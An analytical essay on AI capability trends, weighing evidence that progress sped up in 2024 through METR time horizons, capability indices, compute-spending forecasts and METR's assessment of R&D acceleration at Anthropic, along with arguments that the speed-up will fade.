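Both the ECI and METR's series sped up in 2024. Their agreement would be strong confirmation of the speed-up if the two were independent, but they may have the same flaw.

Benchmark designers try to distinguish the best models of the day. In 2024 they began to publish many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models were trained for. Adding these tests to the ECI could have shifted its measure of general capability towards whatever the newest models did best.

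METR's suite similarly combines different kinds of tasks. The shortest are single steps of software work, while most of the longer ones require many steps in a row. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on single steps would therefore look much faster once models reached the longer tasks, as frontier models were doing around 2024. The flat stretch of difficulty that Fithian found could have added to this effect. WeirdML, which doesn't combine older and newer tests, showed no speed-up, as expected if this objection is right.

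The best reply is that the ECI's equation already allows for benchmarks that separate models more sharply. In the worked example, P and Q are 47 percentage points apart on ARC-AGI and 20 apart on WeirdML, yet both gaps translate into about ten points of capability. Ho and colleagues also tried several variations:

- They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which fitted about equally well.
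- They refitted the index 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.
- Using only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they compared those that developers report in their own announcements with those they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

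These results make it unlikely that a few odd benchmarks drive the index. But they concern the overall fit and the average pace, and none re-estimates the 2024 break with a different mix of benchmarks. The correction for steepness also assumes that every benchmark measures the same underlying ability. If the newer ones mainly measure reasoning, progress in reasoning will appear as progress in general ability.

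The choice of benchmarks clearly matters. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from a different set, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates models' scores using benchmarks from a single field, such as mathematics or software engineering. *Domain-specific ECI* can't settle whether the choice of benchmarks biases the general index, because it takes each benchmark's difficulty and steepness from that index, so any bias would carry over.

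The objection weakens the claim that two independent series agree more than it weakens the claim that models improved faster at mathematics and programming. A direct test would run models from before and after 2024 on the same tasks outside those fields, ranging from very easy to very hard. Few benchmarks can usefully test such a wide range of models, which Epoch AI names as the main limit on its analysis.

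## The case that the speed-up would fade

Progress may well have sped up in 2024 and still be due to slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's own data already showed growth starting to level off. Other forecasters expected a slowdown because reinforcement learning had grown from a small share of training compute to a large one and couldn't keep growing at that rate.

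### An S-curve through METR's data

Ge and colleagues took the 15 record-setting models in METR's original series, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted the equation

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, σ is the same S-shaped function the ECI uses, and γ is the ceiling. The two δ coefficients set the curve's steepness and timing. The curve looks exponential at first, steepens until its inflection point halfway to the ceiling, and then flattens. METR's original paper had put the inflection point of an S-curve far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put theirs at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

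That date implies a ceiling not much above five hours, because GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve fits the data closely. METR published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December, seven weeks before the paper appeared, but that model was not among the 15.

Ge and colleagues also split capability into a base part, which comes from model size and training data, and a reasoning part:

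h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each part follows its own curve over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. If γ₂ × reasoning is 4, reasoning makes the horizon five times as long. With an S-curve for each part, the base part's inflection point falls on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part's on 6 June 2026. On this account, scaling up models became too expensive, but reasoning arrived soon enough to keep the overall trend looking exponential. The combined curve stays near METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it, so growth would stay exponential only with another breakthrough.

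They support this with a theorem about several S-curves multiplied together. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point and at a falling rate until the last, then levels off. Airspeed records followed roughly this pattern, as Scott Alexander describes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). Propellers gave way to turbojets and later ramjets, each improving until it reached its limits, and the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody would pay for a successor.

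The theorem doesn't fit the recent history of AI so well, because the growth rate of such a product can only fall, whereas METR's trend got faster in 2024. The fitted equation can speed up because it includes the "1 +" and because reasoning switches on partway through, but the theorem leaves out both features.

The table gives each curve's typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error that Ge and colleagues report.

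| Curve | Coefficients | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 3 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both S-curves | 6 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 2 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, both splines (flexible joined-up curves) | 14 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, both exponentials | 6 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve easily gets the best score, partly because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimize that score. METR instead fitted its line to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives old and new models equal weight. The score measures errors in minutes, so only the newest models affect it much. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon is 14 minutes, while predicting twice the true value for a four-minute horizon is an error of only four minutes.

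The two-part exponential in the bottom row turns into METR's curve when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's 18 minutes. But it did three times as badly, presumably because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part versions to pass-or-fail results on individual tasks and not to the horizons. The ranking therefore reflects the fitting methods more than the shape of progress. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

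### Why early data can't settle the shape

Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. The table compares that exponential with two S-curves that initially grow at almost the same rate but have different ceilings. All figures are in hours.

| Month | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling of 640 | S-curve, ceiling of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
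| 16 | 16 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| 24 | 64 | 58 | 32 |
| 32 | 256 | 183 | 51 |

At month 16, the lower S-curve is about a third of a doubling below the exponential. A single model's measured horizon could easily be off by half a doubling, so a few models would not be enough to tell the two curves apart. The two S-curves are even closer together, although one has a ceiling ten times the other's. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves, because when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

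By month 24 the lower curve has reached its inflection point, and its doubling time has stretched from four months to eight. So a claim that the inflection point has passed implies that the doubling time has already doubled. But METR's doubling times had been getting shorter. The S-curve still fits because its error is measured in minutes, so it has to be close to the newest horizons but can be far off, in percentage terms, on the old ones.

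### The limit on reinforcement learning

The argument from reinforcement learning doesn't depend on fitting a curve. While reinforcement learning uses a tiny share of training compute, a developer can multiply the amount it uses with little increase in the total. If pretraining uses 99 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses one, doubling the compute for reinforcement learning raises the total by only 1%.

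| Reinforcement learning | Total compute | Share of total | Growth in total from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | – |
| 10 | 109 | 9% | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 199 | 50% | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,099 | 91% | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,099 | 99% | 9.2 times |

If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning starts at 1, the first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning roughly double the total, but the third multiplies it by 5.5. If the total were instead fixed at 100 units, two increases would leave nothing for pretraining. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than total training compute. If the total grows fivefold a year, each tenfold increase takes about 17 months, or longer if developers limit their spending.

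In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his estimate, the next millionfold increase would raise the total cost about a millionfold.

If each tenfold increase adds about the same number of doublings to the time horizon, the horizon has to grow more slowly once the cheap increases run out. The speed-up would then amount to a level shift spread over a couple of years.

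In the 2026 essay *METR Time Horizons*, the author's best guess was that the pace would begin to drop in 2026 and return to a doubling every seven months in 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave the horizon about ten times as long as the old trend implied, a lead equal to roughly two years of progress at the old pace. The author allowed that progress might speed up instead if AI tools made research faster.

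There is decent evidence that reinforcement learning drove much of the speed-up. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and AI, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came entirely from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics also fits this explanation.

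It is less clear when the easy increases ran out. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. That puts Composer 1.5 past the halfway point in the table, but we can't infer the timing of the crossover at OpenAI or Anthropic from one specialised coding model.

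The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that nothing else speeds up when reinforcement learning slows down. SemiAnalysis expects even faster progress now that, by its account, OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems. It also says that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from pretraining while OpenAI made none. Those gains also count against Ge and colleagues' account, in which base capabilities flatten after November 2024. Developers can also find ways to get more out of each unit of reinforcement learning, but the table assumes they don't.

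### The forecasts against later data

The single S-curve has failed, because models have passed its ceiling. That ceiling was about five hours on METR's old tasks. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, so the comparable ceiling is about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That estimate alone was too uncertain to settle much, but by May Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours.

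Ge and colleagues also describe growth as "plateauing or possibly linear", but the linear version was no more accurate. On the new tasks, the frontier horizon rose by about two and a half hours between February and August 2025, then by about eight and a half hours over the next six months.

Alexander ranks the paper first in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of official forecasts that repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would level off. This is a little harsh, since the paper was meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are and called continued exponential growth plausible. But the version for the 2026 ICML conference doesn't soften the claim. It has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and still places the inflection point in the past, though it also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

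For trends that nobody understands well, Alexander prefers Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. AI had been scaling up for about seven years, so he expects seven more, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. But the estimate depends heavily on which trend he means. The faster pace began only in 2024, so the same formula gives about an even chance that it ends within two years. Lindy's law is therefore a poor argument against a return to the old pace, even though it is a good one against an imminent plateau.

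The two-part model has done better than the single S-curve, but by spring it was also too low. It was supposed to follow METR's exponential until July, and by May that exponential had reached about nine hours on the scale of the new tasks, compared with 16 for Mythos Preview. The model's main prediction, that growth flattens after June 2026, can only now begin to be tested. At the inflection point the reasoning part is halfway to its ceiling, so from there it can at most double again, plus the little growth left in the base part.

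Measurements since June mostly show no flattening. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months per doubling shows no plateau, but it averages over a longer period than the months since June. The success rates OpenAI measured on its own research tasks kept rising until October. The best evidence for flattening is Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. If METR's next results show the same slow growth on its own tasks, the two-part model will look much more plausible.

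The essay's forecast hasn't failed either, because its author allowed until 2027 for the old pace to return. But the slowdown expected to begin in 2026 isn't visible yet. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled since October 2025, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That rules out a surge in total training compute, though Anthropic could still have shifted more of it to reinforcement learning. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance, the exception the essay's author had allowed for. But the author had expected AI to double the pace of research only once horizons reached about six months, in early 2028.

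In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that data from released models could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they keep improving faster than the earlier trend. Outsiders will be able to check this when those models, or others as capable, become public.

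For the essay to be right, the time horizons of models released during 2027 would have to double about every seven months. The author named the year in advance, so forecasters won't need the stricter threshold that applies when they search the data for a break. With a new model every two months and the same noise as in the earlier detection example, they would have about a 60% chance of detecting the slowdown by the end of 2027, provided METR has tasks long enough to measure it. At that rate, the horizon would still grow about sixfold between June 2026 and the end of 2027. For the two-part model to be right, the slowdown would have to be much sharper, with the horizon only roughly doubling over the same period.

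## Compute spending as a chosen input

Once reinforcement learning takes up most of training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, which depends largely on how much companies decide to spend. A time trend does not account for that decision, so anyone who extends METR's trend line to 2030 assumes, usually without saying so, that developers will keep raising their spending as fast as before.

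A forecast that assumes compute spending will keep growing at its recent rate soon requires very large sums. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony from its president that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling every year from its 2025 level, it would reach about $3.9 trillion in 2030, roughly 12% of today's US GDP.

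### Trends that depend on policy

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship fitted under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The standard example of this problem, known as the Lucas critique, is inflation. In the data of the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But if a government keeps inflation high on purpose, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and most of the gain in employment disappears. The old data showed little of this effect because governments had not yet pursued the policy for long.

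METR's series has a similar weakness. It covers only years when the leading developers were rapidly increasing their compute, so it contains no example of what happens when they stop.

A forecaster can respond by using one equation to relate capability to compute and a separate forecast for what companies will spend. This is an improvement, but the critique may still apply to the equation. For example, developers who were short of chips would probably work harder on efficient methods, which would change the rate of algorithmic progress.

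Moore's law is an older case of a trend that depended on growing effort, though it seemed to depend only on time. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. Chip companies came to treat the doubling as a target, and from the 1990s they published joint roadmaps of what each part of the industry had to deliver to stay on schedule. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that sustaining the pace took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. The industry could keep up that increase for decades because it was only about 7% a year, whereas OpenAI has been tripling its compute spending annually.

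### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in November 2025 that makes the time horizon depend on compute explicitly. It starts from the rule that horizon growth equals b times the sum of compute growth and algorithmic progress. It then adds an equation for algorithmic progress, based on a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors:

rate of change of A = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

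A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute that developers use for experiments, and k is a constant. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

Suppose E grows at a steady rate. The top of the fraction then grows λ times as fast as E, and the bottom grows β times as fast as A. If the top grows faster, algorithmic progress speeds up, which makes the bottom grow faster as well. If the bottom grows faster, algorithmic progress slows down. The growth rate of A therefore settles where the two are equal:

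growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a developer's research and development (R&D) compute. Both then grow at the same rate, g, and

growth of the horizon = b × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything in front of g is constant, so the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of compute.

In the worked example with a seven-month doubling time, compute doubles twice a year (g = 2), algorithmic efficiency doubles 1.81 times a year, and b is 0.45. This makes λ/β about 0.905, and the constant multiplying g is 0.45 × 1.905, or 0.857. The horizon therefore doubles 1.71 times a year, or every seven months. If compute growth slows to one doubling a year (g = 1), the horizon doubles 0.857 times a year, or every 14 months.

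The full effect takes time because algorithmic progress slows only gradually. If λ is 1, the doubling time rises to 9.5 months as soon as compute growth halves, then to about 12 months after one year and 13 after two. Training and releasing models would add a further lag.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth by reconstructing OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew roughly exponentially at nearly the same rate, which puts the ratio at about one. But any two quantities that grow exponentially have a constant ratio of growth rates, so this result doesn't show that more compute caused the longer time horizons.

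The comparison within the Llama and Qwen families is better evidence that compute matters, but it doesn't test the equation for algorithmic progress. That equation produces the rise from 9.5 months to 14, so most of the predicted slowdown rests on theory.

### A forecast from OpenAI's budget

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows close to its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows.

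The slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, it delays that horizon by seven years compared with simple extrapolation.

The delay grows with the difficulty of the milestone. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, every doubling that remains when the slowdown begins takes an extra seven months. A milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one that is 12 doublings away arrives seven years late. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length.

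The delays also depend on whether b stays constant. When Whitfill and colleagues let b decline with scale, as their data weakly suggested it does, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

Progress since then has been faster than projected, so those dates are now too late. If METR's latest pace continues, the 50% time horizon would reach one month in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

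The faster pace is also evidence against the model itself. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, cutting the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would have required compute growth to rise from fourfold a year to about fifteenfold. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and METR found that progress sped up at Anthropic without faster growth in training compute. Reasoning training, AI assistance with research and changes to METR's test are better explanations for the faster pace.

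The model could still be right about slowdowns. If the constant has roughly doubled, halving compute growth would still double the doubling time, but from 3.6 months to about seven. However, a constant that has changed once can change again, possibly in response to the slowdown itself.

### When AI does the research

The equation for algorithmic progress includes compute for experiments but not researchers. Whitfill and colleagues left researchers out partly for simplicity and partly because they think compute may well be the main bottleneck. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms so quickly that progress can accelerate without more chips.

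In an appendix, they add research labour, L, by replacing E in the equation with E^(1−α) × L^α. They use rough estimates for OpenAI (α = 0.67 and λ/β = 0.95) and assume that its staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so a seven-month doubling time becomes about 13 months.

That calculation covers human staff, but AI agents could make research labour grow much faster. With the same estimates, labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently been doubling about every month. Doubling agent use doesn't double useful research labour, but sevenfold annual growth now looks possible.

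The same equation gives a rough condition for runaway progress. Suppose compute stays fixed and every gain in algorithmic efficiency lets a developer run more AI researchers, so that L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(αλ−β), which rises over time only if α × (λ/β) is greater than 1. Here the product is 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64, so progress would still slow, though much more gradually than with a fixed human staff.

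Better algorithms would probably also make each AI researcher more capable. If effective labour grew more than about 1.6 times as fast as A, progress would accelerate even without new chips. The estimates of α and λ/β come from one company and are far too uncertain to rule this out. But the equation assumes that labour can substitute for experiments. If experiments strictly limit progress, even a huge number of AI researchers would add little.

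### The case for extending the investment trend

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, starts from the opposite baseline. It argues that forecasters should look at how fast each input has grown and why, then assume the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. It applies this method to compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and finds no compelling reason for any of them to halt progress before 2030.

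Training compute has grown an estimated four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. The cluster to train such a model would cost roughly $200 billion. AI companies' revenue was tripling each year, and at that rate it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, so investors might consider the expense worthwhile. Training would also require gigawatts of power, and synthetic data would probably have to make up for a shortage of human writing.

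This analysis is more careful than extending a trend line because it examines what each part of the trend would require. It also lists what could break the trend: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, or AI that automates a large part of research, which would speed progress up.

The largest training runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, which the authors expected to grow 2.3-fold a year, or about 64-fold in five years. A run 1,000 times larger after five years would therefore need about 39% of the world's capacity, unless it lasted longer. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year instead, the run would need about 21%. Either is possible, but only if one company controls a very large share of the world's chips.

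Epoch AI and Whitfill et al. broadly agree that compute drives progress and differ mainly over what companies will choose to do. OpenAI's projection keeps compute close to its old trend until about 2028, so data from 2026 can't distinguish the two forecasts.

### Chips sold, chips installed and the largest training run

Estimates of "compute growth" from 2026 range from 2.5-fold a year to about fivefold, largely because they measure different things.

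| Quantity | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | since 2024 |
| Computing power of all chips sold to date | 2.6-fold | year to mid-2026 |
| Capacity of those chips to run agents | 4.6-fold | year to mid-2026 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold a year | since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about fourfold a year | 2024 and 2025 |
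| Largest language model training runs | about fivefold a year | since 2020 |

The top row comes from Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

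Installed compute is the total of past sales minus retired chips, so it responds to changes in sales with a delay. Suppose sales grow sixfold a year for some time, then 2.5-fold a year for two years, and then stop growing. The table does not subtract retired chips.

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Total installed | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 times | 7.2 | 6 times |
| 2 | 15 | 2.5 times | 22.2 | 3.1 times |
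| 3 | 37.5 | 2.5 times | 59.7 | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 37.5 | none | 97.2 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 37.5 | none | 134.7 | 1.4 times |

Growth in the total slows in years 2 and 3 even though sales grow at a steady rate, and the total keeps growing in years 4 and 5 even though sales do not. A forecaster who watches only installed compute would therefore be slow to notice a fall in spending. Buyers also need time to install what they have bought. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

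A leading developer's compute can grow faster than the world total if the developer takes a larger share of it. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% share and quadruple their compute each year while the world's compute triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production allowed.

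The largest training run can also grow faster than its developer's total compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that training uses about a tenth of R&D compute and experiments use most of the rest. If total R&D compute doubled each year, a developer could still quadruple its training compute each year by raising training's share to 20% after one year and 40% after two. A third year of quadrupling would raise the share to 80%, and the developer would have to cut back on experiments. Whitfill and colleagues' formula assumes fixed shares, so it would predict the slowdown too early in this case. Outsiders would struggle to see the shift because they have had little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025.

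Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, from November 2026, measures how well chips run AI agents. An agent on a long task must keep a lot of text in memory, so memory and the speed of connections between chips matter as well as raw arithmetic. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 times for the growth. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of its older H200, but in a test on one real model, the GB300 achieved only about half its calculated speed.

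Much of the 4.6-fold increase is probably a one-time jump. Nvidia's next platform should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. But while the fast growth lasts, it may speed up reinforcement learning more than we would expect from the arithmetic figures, because models in training also have to generate long attempts at tasks.

### How much a change in spending would matter

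The table applies the proportional model to different rates of compute growth. Fourfold growth is assumed to give METR's original doubling time in one column and its latest in the other.

| Compute growth a year | Doubling time, original pace | Doubling time, latest pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.5 times | 10.6 months | 5.4 months |
| 2 times | 14 months | 7.2 months |
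| 1.3 times | 37 months | 19 months |

The 2.5-fold row shows what would happen if the leading developers used up their room to expand and then grew only in line with current chip sales. The bottom row shows the eventual result of flat spending, based on Epoch AI's estimate that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Reaching that result would take years, because installed compute keeps growing after sales level off.

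So far, companies have chosen to spend more. In May 2026, Epoch AI described capital spending by the largest cloud companies as growing at a steady 70% a year. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts third-quarter spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion, up 118% on a year earlier, and analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity and some to maintaining existing systems, so not all of it buys chips.

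Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Because chips are also becoming more cost-effective, the computing power this buys would grow roughly fivefold a year at Anthropic and fourfold at OpenAI.

This spending increasingly depends on outside money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's experience that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. But Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers have no room left to grow within existing capital spending, total capital spending would have to more than double each year, from around $1 trillion, to keep their compute growing fourfold annually. It considers this feasible only if AI starts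 to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Governments can also restrict the input. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More Than a Year* (2026) uses satellite images to show that US developers started 28% less data centre capacity in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, although October was the second-biggest month on record. Governors or governors-elect in nine states, which hold 41% of planned US capacity, have imposed or promised a pause. Most of these pauses would affect projects not yet under construction, so any effect on compute would probably take a year or more to appear.

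## METR's measurement of faster progress inside Anthropic

Outsiders rarely learn how much compute an AI company uses to train its models or how well its unreleased models perform, so they struggle to tell whether faster progress comes from more compute or from something else. In 2026, Anthropic let METR look at this kind of data. A small METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

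METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research, and whether some bottleneck would prevent a further speed-up. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

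Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some disagreed, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI, which grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

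### How the ratio works

The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

To measure a speed-up, Anthropic fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. In symbols,

score = a + s × t + d × max(0, t − t₀)

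Here t is the date, t₀ is the breakpoint, s is the earlier slope and d is the change in slope. The last term is zero until the breakpoint and adds d to the slope afterward, so the later slope is s + d and its ratio to the earlier slope is (s + d)/s.

The ratio divides the recent slope by the earlier one, so it is sensitive to the earlier slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a commenter who redrew METR's chart (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. With a ratio of 1.9, the earlier slope would be about 15 points a year. If Anthropic's normal pace before October 2025 was 18 points a year, the ratio would be 1.6. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look too large.

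The estimated speedup also depends on where the analyst puts the breakpoint. Suppose the true pace rises from 15 to 29 points a year in October, with a new model every two months. If an analyst who knows the old trend exactly puts the breakpoint six months too early, the later line is also fitted to six months of slow progress. After a year of faster progress, the fitted ratio of new pace to old is then about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

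The choice of models makes a similar difference. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The ratio probably falls because some of those companies had already sped up in 2024, which would make the earlier slope steeper.

The scale itself is also uncertain, because researchers have to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. A different assumption can stretch one part of the scale relative to another. If the top of the scale stretches by a fifth, recent gains there look a fifth faster. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the scale or the choice of models. METR's looser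 range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore the better one to use.

### A faster pace or one big jump

A single jump can also produce a high ratio. Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year both before and after the breakpoint, but a model released six months after the breakpoint scores 10 points above the trend, and later models keep that gain. If a model is released every two months and the old trend is known, the fitted ratio after a year is 1.8, even though the underlying pace hasn't changed.

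More data should help show which explanation is right. If the jump was a one-off, later models will improve at the old pace and the ratio will fall, to about 1.5 after a second year. If the pace has risen, the ratio should stay near its current level.

Anthropic's public models left both explanations open because much of the apparent speed-up came from Claude Mythos. In spring, Todd could still treat Mythos as a single data point that extra compute might explain. Anthropic later published a ratio of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. The ratio rose as they arrived, whereas it should have fallen if the speed-up had been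 a one-off jump.

This is decent evidence that the pace changed, but it comes from a few closely related models. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models and score within 1.7 points of them. dprkay therefore suspects that each pair shares a pretrained model, in which case the unreleased ones add little independent information. dprkay also finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data well. If that fit is right, progress sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

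### Compute, AI assistance and other causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Training compute at Anthropic rises every year and contributes to progress in both periods, so it could explain the change of pace only if its own growth had sped up. Under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, that growth would have had to speed up far more than Epoch AI's spending estimates suggest. METR also had Anthropic's own figures for training.

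METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. This subjective judgment draws on interviews, surveys and internal data, and METR describes it as very uncertain. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, according to Brinsa, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

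If the total speed-up is twofold and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (2.0 − 1) = 1.8

times the earlier rate. The AI Futures Project reads the speed-up from AI as about 1.7. The two figures may differ only because there are several reasonable ways to do the calculation.

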